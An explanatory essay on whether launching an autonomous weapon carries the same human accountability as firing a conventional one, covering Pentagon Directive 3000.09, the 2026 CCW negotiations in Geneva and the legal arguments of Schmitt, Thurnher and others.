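# The human in the loop when a weapon is fired and when an autonomous system is launched

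## What separates firing a weapon from launching an autonomous one

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies have for decades used autonomous close-in guns to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Newer autonomous weapons fly over an area and search it for something to strike. A person still has to launch them, which here means activating them for a mission. Is the person who launches such a weapon in the loop in the same sense as a rifleman?

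Much of the dispute over who answers for autonomous weapons is about how launching one compares with firing an ordinary weapon. Some officials and lawyers argue that the law of armed conflict (the rules on how war is fought, also called international humanitarian law) covers the person who launches just as it covers the person who fires, so somebody is always accountable. This is the equivalence argument. The United States has long taken a position close to it in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates maintain that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters and that commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems remain accountable. No treaty settles the matter, and the November 2026 conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's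 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to strike it and striking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the weapon's strikes once it is active.

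The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Out of the loop" corresponds to full autonomy. Weapons with a human supervisor "on the loop" are also autonomous under the directive's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), because they can select and engage targets without further input.

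On these definitions, the answer to the opening question is no, because a rifleman approves a shot at someone, while the person who launches an autonomous weapon approves a mission.

The definitions are easy to stretch. The Congressional Research Service's primer classes "fire and forget" missiles as in the loop because a human picked the target, even though the missile guides itself there. *Principles into Practice* describes one such weapon, the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and computes an intercept. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on whether the loop refers to the pilot's decision to launch or to the missile's guidance.

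If the loop is defined broadly enough, every weapon has a human in it, because somebody switched the weapon on. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". Taken literally, that would exclude every weapon that a person launches. It is more useful to set these labels aside for now and ask what the person knows about the particular target, when the last human decision is made, and whether anyone can reverse it.

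### Four acts

A soldier who aims a rifle at a man and fires can see the man's uniform, his weapon, and perhaps his raised hands. The soldier can hold fire until the moment of pulling the trigger, a fraction of a second before the bullet arrives. Nobody can call the bullet back, but very little can change while it is in the air. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends the lawful use of autonomous weapons, compares an infantryman clearing a trench with the pilot of a fast jet strafing it. The infantryman can look directly at enemies and hear them scream, and so can often tell who is too badly wounded to fight. The pilot has virtually no chance of telling. Riflemen do shoot the wrong people, in the dark or in a panic, but the mistake is about a particular person the soldier chose to shoot.

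In a remotely piloted drone strike, the crew may be on a different continent from the target, but little time passes between their decision and its effect. They watch a person or vehicle on a video feed, sometimes for hours, and may come to know the target's movements better than a rifleman would. But they see from above, usually without sound, and depend on intelligence staff to tell them who the person is. If they fire a laser-guided missile, a crew member has to keep the laser on the target for the seconds it takes to arrive. If a child walks into view, the crew can often steer the missile into empty ground. The last human decision therefore comes after the trigger is pulled, shortly before impact. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand in this way.

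When a commander launches a subsonic cruise missile at fixed coordinates a thousand kilometres away, more than an hour passes before it strikes. Planners have chosen a particular building, for reasons they could write down, but they cannot know who will be inside or walking past when the missile arrives. For most purposes the launch is the last human decision, although some missiles, including later versions of the American Tomahawk, carry a data link that lets controllers redirect them in flight. If the target was a headquarters that has since moved out and refugees have moved in, a missile that is not redirected will hit the refugees, in a building that humans selected.

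The last of the four acts is the launch of a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and destroys them. The person who launches a loitering munition decides where it will search, for how long, and for what target profile. A target profile is a description, in sensor data or software, of the kind of object the weapon will strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction as examples.

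The person who launches an autonomous weapon against radars may have good grounds for thinking that some are in the area. But according to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. There may be no target yet at launch, because the enemy may not switch on its radar until an hour later. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), traces this to the role of the weapon's surroundings, which partly trigger the force. The human decision can therefore come earlier than with traditional weapons, and it rests on assumptions about later circumstances.

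An operator can reverse the launch only if the radio link works and someone is monitoring the weapon. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can intervene. But militaries have a strong reason to want weapons that work without the link, since an enemy can jam it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets where jamming has cut off radio control. Once such a weapon is in the air and out of contact, its launch is as irreversible as a rifle shot, but the situation around it can keep changing for perhaps an hour.

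A cruise missile, like an autonomous weapon, can fly for an hour beyond recall, and few lawyers think that this delay alone puts its user in a new legal position. The two differ in what the human has judged. The person launching a cruise missile has judged a particular object, whereas the person launching a loitering munition has judged a description, together with an area and a period in which things that fit it ought to be lawful targets. The description can also fit the wrong thing, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* concedes that an anti-tank weapon of this kind may engage heavy construction vehicles if there are any in the area.

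The article nonetheless argues that an autonomous weapon, once deployed, only executes a process, much as a guided missile follows its programming or a shell follows the path its gun gave it, and that none of them is "deciding" where to hit. This seems right about the machine, but it explains less about the human's role. A shell that drifts has missed the point its crew chose, whereas a munition that strikes an excavator because the excavator resembles a tank has followed its target profile correctly and hit an object that no human had considered.

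Real weapons do not always fit into one of the four categories. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is then unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one at a time, since that would shift the attack from a target that humans had selected towards a search for anything that looks like a tank. A weapon can also change category without any change to its hardware, because its category depends as much on how a force chooses to use it as on what it can do. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop.

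### The rules of attack and the ways of answering for them

An attacker must follow three basic rules, whatever the weapon. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and it protects combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack, set out in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to verify targets, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

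These rules permit an attack that the attacker knows will kill civilians, provided that the target is military, the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce the harm, and the harm is not excessive. A civilian death therefore does not prove a breach, whether a bullet or a loitering munition caused it.

The law provides two main forms of accountability when someone breaks the rules. Under individual criminal responsibility, a person can be tried for a war crime, but can be imprisoned only if the prosecution proves the mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or recklessness that the crime requires. State responsibility obliges a state to answer and make reparation for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, even if no individual soldier is found guilty. An accountability gap exists when no person or body can be made to answer for unlawful harm.

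### What "the same rules apply" can mean

People who equate firing a weapon with launching an autonomous one usually argue in a single sentence that the same rules apply. That sentence can express three separate claims, each tested in the sections that follow.

It may mean only that the same rules bind both people. There is more agreement on this than the heated debate suggests. The ICRC and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* both treat the attack as a human act and place the legal duties on the humans who plan it and carry it out. They disagree about the weapons themselves. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, while *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law will sometimes require a commander to use an autonomous weapon when the alternative is a bomb that would kill more civilians.

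The same rule can require different conduct from different people, because the law judges those who plan, authorise or carry out an attack on the information reasonably available to them at the time. This standard goes back to the Hostages Case, the trial of German generals at Nuremberg. An infantryman in a trench must spare a wounded enemy whom a strafing pilot may lawfully hit, because only the infantryman can see the wound. So even if the same rules apply to firing a weapon and launching an autonomous one, it does not follow that a person who takes as much care over a launch as a decent soldier takes over a shot has done enough.

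It is not obvious whether the person who launches an autonomous weapon has less to answer for, because they know less about the eventual target, or must check much more beforehand, because they are about to give up the chance to look. The ICRC takes the second view and would have the user assess in advance every strike the weapon might make.

The remaining claim is that somebody can be held to account as readily in both cases. This claim matters most to the victims, and a person could reject it while accepting everything above. If a rifleman shoots a farmer, investigators can ask what the rifleman saw and why he fired. Suppose instead that a loitering munition destroys an excavator and kills its driver. Nobody saw the excavator or formed any intention about it, so investigators have to ask what the person who launched the weapon knew about the area some time earlier, what its makers and testers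 had said about its mistakes, and whether its records show why it struck. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weapon can be used lawfully only if its operation and effects can be traced back to particular people, because otherwise neither a court nor another state could assign responsibility.

"As readily" also makes this a comparison. If armies rarely punish anyone for a bad rifle shot, then the person who launches an autonomous weapon could be just as accountable as the rifleman and still, in practice, go unpunished.

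## Whether any rule requires a human in the loop

For conventional weapons, neither US policy nor any treaty requires a human in the loop, though defence officials sometimes say that their rules do. US policy calls for human judgment but does not specify when someone must exercise it. The non-binding texts that states have agreed in Geneva are similar. If the rules did require a human in the loop, launching an autonomous weapon would break them, since nobody approves the individual strikes that follow, and there would be little point in asking whether one requirement covers both launching and firing.

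### The Pentagon's standard

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its central provision requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters left it out on purpose. Horowitz, a political scientist, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive.

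He objects that people use the phrase in two senses. In the first, a human is always in the loop, because someone authorises the use of force, approves the mission and sends the forces out. In the second, a human watches over each engagement as it happens, which even many conventional weapons do not allow. The directive requires only an informed human decision before the use of force.

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, shows how small the role of human judgment can be. An operator normally controls the gun directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode if more missiles are coming in than a person can track. The gun then engages them by itself. Horowitz finds human judgment at two levels, in the commander who authorises the gun's use to protect the ship and in the operator who switches it to automatic, but neither of them judges any particular missile.

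Horowitz reasons the same way about a future air-to-air missile that would operate where communications have failed. It would switch on a seeker, look for a target with computer vision and attack, and nobody could overrule it after launch. He argues that an accountable human has still made the decision, because a commander has authorised force and an operator has launched the missile. For him, the difference from today's radar-guided missiles is that the seeker is smarter. That is fair if the pilot has already found a hostile aircraft, as with an AMRAAM, but if the missile has to find the aircraft, the seeker is doing part of what used to be the pilot's job.

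The word "appropriate" can cover both cases. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the standard has lacked a clear definition. In Horowitz's examples of the missile and of an autonomous aircraft hunting bombers, a commander's authorisation counts as the judgment. It is hard to think of a deliberate, authorised launch that would fail such a test.

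In practice, the directive has more effect through its review process. Every weapon with autonomous functions must pass tests meant to show that it works as intended and rarely fails. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon leaders twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Those leaders check, among other things, that forces could use the weapon lawfully, a condition that every American weapon must meet anyway. Weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from this extra review, as are non-lethal weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need. The directive does not cover research, prototyping or experiments.

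The policy bans no type of autonomous weapon, but Horowitz expects some to be much harder to get through review than others. It is easier to show that an algorithm can recognise enemy ships or aircraft than that it can tell whether a particular person is a combatant, and he thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a narrow mission and a good deal of human oversight. These are predictions about what reviewers will accept on the evidence, so better technology could change them even if the policy stayed the same.

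Horowitz reports that senior defence leaders sometimes speak of a human-in-the-loop requirement, although no such rule exists. He attributes this to the size of the department and to confusion between the two senses of the phrase. He also recalls a senior Air Force official who spoke of the service's commitment to "meaningful human control", a contested standard under which people must control a weapon's use well enough to judge its effects and answer for them. The US government has consistently opposed that phrase, arguing that it implies more supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive.

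Horowitz worries that such statements will discourage the armed services from building weapons that policy allows. They could also mislead the public, a danger he does not dwell on. An official who says a human must approve every strike is promising a safeguard the department never adopted, and people who rely on that promise may expect, after a bad strike, to find someone who looked at the target and approved the attack.

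Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

### Washington in 2026

Horowitz pointed out in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive. The Arms Control Association still described it as established policy in summer 2026. In July 2026, Just Security argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update.

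Congress may put parts of the directive into law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write the existing review process into statute and require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also tried to specify what that phrase requires. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, receive adequate data about what the weapons are doing, and intervene or shut them down. The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also have to keep a central log of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

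These provisions would come close to requiring a human on the loop, which goes well beyond the directive. Horowitz's missile that nobody can overrule after launch would be hard to reconcile with a duty to include methods of intervention, unless the final text or the Pentagon's lawyers allowed it. The records might matter more than the methods of intervention in deciding who is responsible for an unlawful strike, because they would give investigators evidence besides the memory of the person who launched the weapon.

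The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Republicans accepted them into the base text. The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, in the same year that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. It would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft has no legal force unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

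The Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and want to send the president a nominee for commander by January 7. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and integrate them across the force. Creating a new combatant command takes an act of Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

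The plan, as Vincent describes it, does not change the directive's standard or its reviews. The command could still put pressure on them, since a four-star headquarters whose purpose is speed would have good reason to want quick approvals.

Companies that supply AI have also set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which prohibits no autonomous weapon. But a supplier's condition works only through a contract, covers only that company's software, and gives the victims of a strike no claim against anybody.

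### What the experts agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles drawn up by a group of government experts. One holds that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Supporters and opponents of a treaty can both approve of this principle because it settles so little. It rules out blaming the weapon, but it does not identify which human is accountable or require that person to have seen the target, and it would be compatible with nobody ever being convicted. Later drafts kept the principle. Stop Killer Robots' *Box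 V* (2026), a statement the campaign group delivered to the experts in March, welcomed its inclusion in the text then under discussion.

The experts adopted a fuller document on September 4, 2026, after three years of work. Their report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, sets out "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

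In the December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon could still count as autonomous if a human had set its target parameters. According to the UN transcript of the session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the final version shortly before the group adopted it. He distinguished between attackers who themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and attackers who give the weapon a class of targets and let it determine which objects to strike. Only in the second case does the weapon clearly still count as autonomous.

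Under the chair's explanation, drones that arrive after the tanks have scattered are still pursuing a formation that humans identified, as long as the drones can tell its tanks from any others. The brigade can apply this test, though not easily.

The limits of the category are less clear. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, whereas the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may find the target, another validate it and a third fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old. If Sari is right, it may also be hard to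 say in advance who "the person who launches" is, since the officer who activates the launcher may not control the sensor that picks the target.

The December draft and the spring drafts that followed used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The final report refers to "control and human judgment" and makes them a requirement for complying with the law of armed conflict. During the drafting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch asked governments the central question of whether a human must always have direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand.

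The agreed text appears to allow a human to be in the loop only when the system is launched. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption, records Italy's delegate describing control under the report as exercised "directly or indirectly". Türkiye had gone further before the adoption, putting on record its reading that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. This is one state's interpretation, but nothing other delegations reported about the text contradicts it on constant control. A person who sets the area, the time and the target profile and then launches the weapon could plausibly claim to have exercised indirect control.

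According to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards from earlier drafts, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Depending on its wording, that requirement could have come close to putting a human in the loop. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds, from the same anonymously sourced report, that diplomats from the two countries reworked the text in the last 15 hours of talks and deleted phrases requiring forces to operate these weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

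Some delegates described similar losses on the record. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every previous version, and that the final text failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. The US delegate said instead that the group had run out of time to agree on how existing rules apply to these weapons and on when states should review modified ones.

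Of these, the loss of traceability is the most serious for accountability, because investigators with no shooter to question need another way to trace a strike to a person. The states could not agree to ask for traceability. The report contains measures on responsibility and accountability, and in den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that its safeguards rest on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is a useful duty to place on someone about to launch a weapon, but it is less help to those investigating a strike afterwards.

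### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday, November 16, and ran past its scheduled Friday close into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) recounts that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.

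Its supporters then cut back the text to try to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed.

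The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the expert group will draft in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, governments will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold objects that this process gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules. It does, but the text they turned down also required consensus and would have given them the same veto. The change of verb probably hurt the treaty's supporters less than the loss of any commitment to a binding result or to prohibitions. A group instructed to write prohibitions would have had to argue about which weapons to prohibit, whereas the new group can fulfil its mandate by spending two years restating existing law.

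Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to Jurist, the majority's main reason was a belief that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Individual governments had given other reasons at the preparatory meeting. Austria feared that differing national interpretations would undermine the law, and wanted a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". New Zealand argued that common obligations would strengthen compliance. Mexico's main concern was that the technology was developing too fast for more years of deliberation.

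Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. In its view, existing law applies in full, the weapons can reduce harm in war, and each state should decide how to exercise human control. It began the conference by blocking the agenda and also raised procedural objections. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

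The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms, in keeping with its view that existing law is enough. In September, its delegate had asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges between states about their own practice. The record supports reading this as either a sincere request for better drafting or a way to delay a decision.

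Other states were also cautious. India warned against stigmatising new technologies, and wanted the group to keep deliberating and to let states compare how they apply the principles already agreed. Türkiye opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding instrument. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not commit itself to a treaty.

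Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere could be adopted without the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined. Singapore's delegate had said in September that many people regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that it could hardly be effective if the states with the most significant autonomous weapons stayed out.

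## The case that the same rules bind both

The equivalence argument is the legal reasoning behind the view that existing law is enough. At its strongest, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on people, and on the states and armed groups they fight for. It imposes none on weapons.
2. Launching an autonomous weapon is a human decision to attack.
3. Anyone who decides to attack must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, whatever weapon they use.
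4. Therefore the person who launches answers for the attack just as the person who shoots does.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. The CCW expert group's December 2025 draft listed obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and applied the law to every weapon regardless of its technology. Premise 3 is almost as hard to dispute, and it supports the modest claim that the same rules bind both people.

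Premise 2 must support the claim that someone who takes as much care over a launch as a decent soldier takes over a shot has done enough. It does so only if launching is the same kind of decision as shooting, and not merely another decision made by a human.

The claim that somebody can be held to account as readily in both cases depends on step 4, where "answers for" is ambiguous. The phrase may mean only that the launcher owes a legal duty, which follows from the premises. It may also mean that investigators could show a breach and a court or an army could punish it. This second meaning depends on evidence and criminal law, and the premises cover neither.

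### Schmitt and Thurnher's reply to the campaign for a ban

In its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it saw no fair and effective way to assign responsibility for what the weapons did. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, answered in *A Reply to the Critics* (2013). He and Jeffrey Thurnher, an army officer who taught law there, developed the answer in *Out of the Loop* (2013).

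Schmitt's main complaint is that Human Rights Watch confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. The Scud missiles Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to reliably hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert.

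Schmitt treats autonomous weapons the same way. Even one that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful against a tank formation in remote desert, or against warships far from any shipping route. In his view, an operator who uses such a weapon where soldiers and civilians are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Commanders who ordered the attack, or who knew it was coming and failed to stop it, are also criminally responsible.

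The argument is most persuasive here because it explains how someone who launches a weapon can be at fault without having chosen the victim. A crew that fires a Scud at a city does not choose which apartment block the missile hits, but the crew is at fault because of what it knew beforehand about the missile and the city. Investigators can establish what the crew knew without asking what anyone saw at the moment of impact.

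But the Scud is an easy case, since almost any launch at a city would be unlawful. The example is less useful for judging a munition that usually recognises tanks, launched over an area that might contain a few excavators. Schmitt also moves quickly from a breach of the rules to a war crime, although a conviction also requires proof of the mental element.

Some scholars objected that a machine cannot weigh military advantage against civilian lives. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that machines are unlikely to manage this in the foreseeable future, but answer that humans still do the weighing, only earlier. For example, someone might decide how much civilian harm would be acceptable in destroying one tank, and program the weapon not to fire if the harm would exceed that limit. In his own article, Schmitt wants such limits to be very conservative, and adjustable as the fighting changes.

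Schmitt and Thurnher place the "decisive juncture" at the moment when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander has to understand the weapon's range, its blast radius, and the values that others have built into its software, and then judge whether it will behave lawfully in that particular place. The legal test would be whether the decision was reasonable, which depends on how many features of the battlefield the weapon could assess, how accurately it could assess them, how quickly conditions were changing, and whether the programmed limits suited those conditions.

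They also concede that a launch generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after a human last programmed it. For instance, planners may have studied when civilians use a road, but those habits may change before the weapon attacks. So two of the leading defenders of the equivalence argument accept that a person launching the weapon must consider things that a rifleman can ignore.

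Schmitt adds a limit that would rule out many launches. The law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a weapon under human control could do the same job with less harm to civilians and without significant risk to its operator. He regards this rule as the key to the controversy. The rule also gives a reason not to ban autonomous weapons, since a ban could force a commander to use a cruder weapon that would kill more civilians.

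The two authors conclude that humans are "never really 'out of the loop'" and will always be accountable. The first claim is true if the loop includes programming and launch, and the second is true if accountability means that a human always owes the legal duty. But they also predict that any recklessness or criminal misuse "will result in accountability" through the existing system of war crimes investigators and courts, and they had no case to support this. They believed that no fully autonomous weapon had yet gone beyond the design stage, although Israel's Harpy, by then about twenty years old, fits their definition.

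### A decision made in advance

A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous control is human control*, gives the most careful defence of premise 2. (The blog's disclaimer says that posts do not represent the ICRC's position.) The post argues that an autonomous weapon is a weapon connected to a computer that runs software written by people. The computer does not take over a decision from the operator, because an object cannot make decisions in that sense. An attacker who chooses an autonomous weapon is choosing a decision process that humans defined earlier over a human decision made "live" during the attack.

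On this view, autonomy changes the kind of decision people make but doesn't remove it. Some operators would still choose individual targets. Others would make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software to apply them. The legal duties would be the same in both cases, but an attacker could sometimes rely on the weapon to meet them, and at other times people would have to be closely involved.

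The post is right that nothing about the software makes the launch less human. But premise 2 also requires the launch to be one person's decision to attack, and that is less clear. Engineers may have defined the target profile years earlier, in another country, without any particular battle in mind, while the officer who launches may have little idea how the profile works. Both have made human decisions, but possibly neither has judged whether this weapon should attack in this place. Schmitt and Thurnher avoid the problem by requiring the commander to understand the values in the software, which works only to the extent that commanders can.

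In the comments, one reader asked how programmers could still control a weapon that learns. The reply was that developers would have to limit in advance what the weapon could learn, and test the learning software like any other software. The reply did not settle whether lawyers would need to review the weapon again each time it acquired a significant new behaviour.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability" for those involved in using fully autonomous weapons. Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and former Air Force lawyer, replied in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that nobody can guarantee accountability, but that the law has sufficient tools to impose it when appropriate. He also argued that autonomous weapons are not exempt from the rules for other weapons.

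Dunlap is right to reject guaranteed punishment as the test, since no army can guarantee that it will punish every unlawful rifle shot. But the tools for punishing unlawful shots may still work less well for launches of autonomous systems.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the Pentagon's Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies in Hawaii, argues that launches could even be easier to investigate than shootings. It points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, shaped by fear, memory and lack of time. A system using AI can record what information it considered and which options it rejected, and those records are evidence against a commander. This is the best reason to think that people who launch autonomous systems might be held to account at least as readily as those who fire weapons. But it holds only if the army builds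 such records into its weapons, preserves them after a bad strike and lets investigators read them.

### The American version

The United States has made the same case in Geneva for years. Its 2017 paper for the expert group, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, described the law of war as a "robust and appropriate framework for the regulation of all weapons". Its 2018 paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, argued that if weapons do what commanders and operators intend, they can carry out their users' intention to obey the law and minimise harm to civilians. Its 2019 paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, discussed how the new technology might strengthen compliance.

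The argument from intention is good as long as the weapon is reliable and its target profile matches what the commander meant. A munition that misidentifies an excavator as a tank does not carry out the commander's intention. The American case therefore depends on reliability, and the United States weakened that case if, as reported, it helped remove the reliability requirement from the Geneva text.

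In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States urged states to spell out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and pointed to draft articles it had proposed with several other governments. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) published with annotations, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the same provision in the 2012 version as evidence that the United States accepts accountability. The provision shows whom the Pentagon regards as bound, but it sets out no consequences for those who break the law.

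According to the Lieber Institute, US delegates also argue that a fixed standard of human control would hold back American forces against enemies who face no such limit, and that no single standard could suit every weapon. A defensive system under attack from drones may need less human input in real time than a loitering munition over a city. In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported from the session that many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

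The American account spreads responsibility over a weapon's whole life. Lawyers review the weapon before it reaches the field, commanders set the limits of the mission, and operators monitor the weapon and step in when necessary. Without a radio link, only the review and the commander's limits remain. The Lieber Institute's contributors warn that this flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive" without further safeguards, such as minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

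### How good are the precedents?

Those who hold that the same rules apply to firing a weapon and launching an autonomous system can point to weapons that have long operated without direct human control. They argue that if lawyers accept those weapons, they have already accepted the principle that a weapon may operate this way.

The long-range cruise missile is the precedent for distance and delay between launch and strike. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the American AGM-129A, which could fly up to 2,000 miles in roughly four hours. It is a poor precedent for a weapon that has to find its own target, because planners chose the missile's target before launch.

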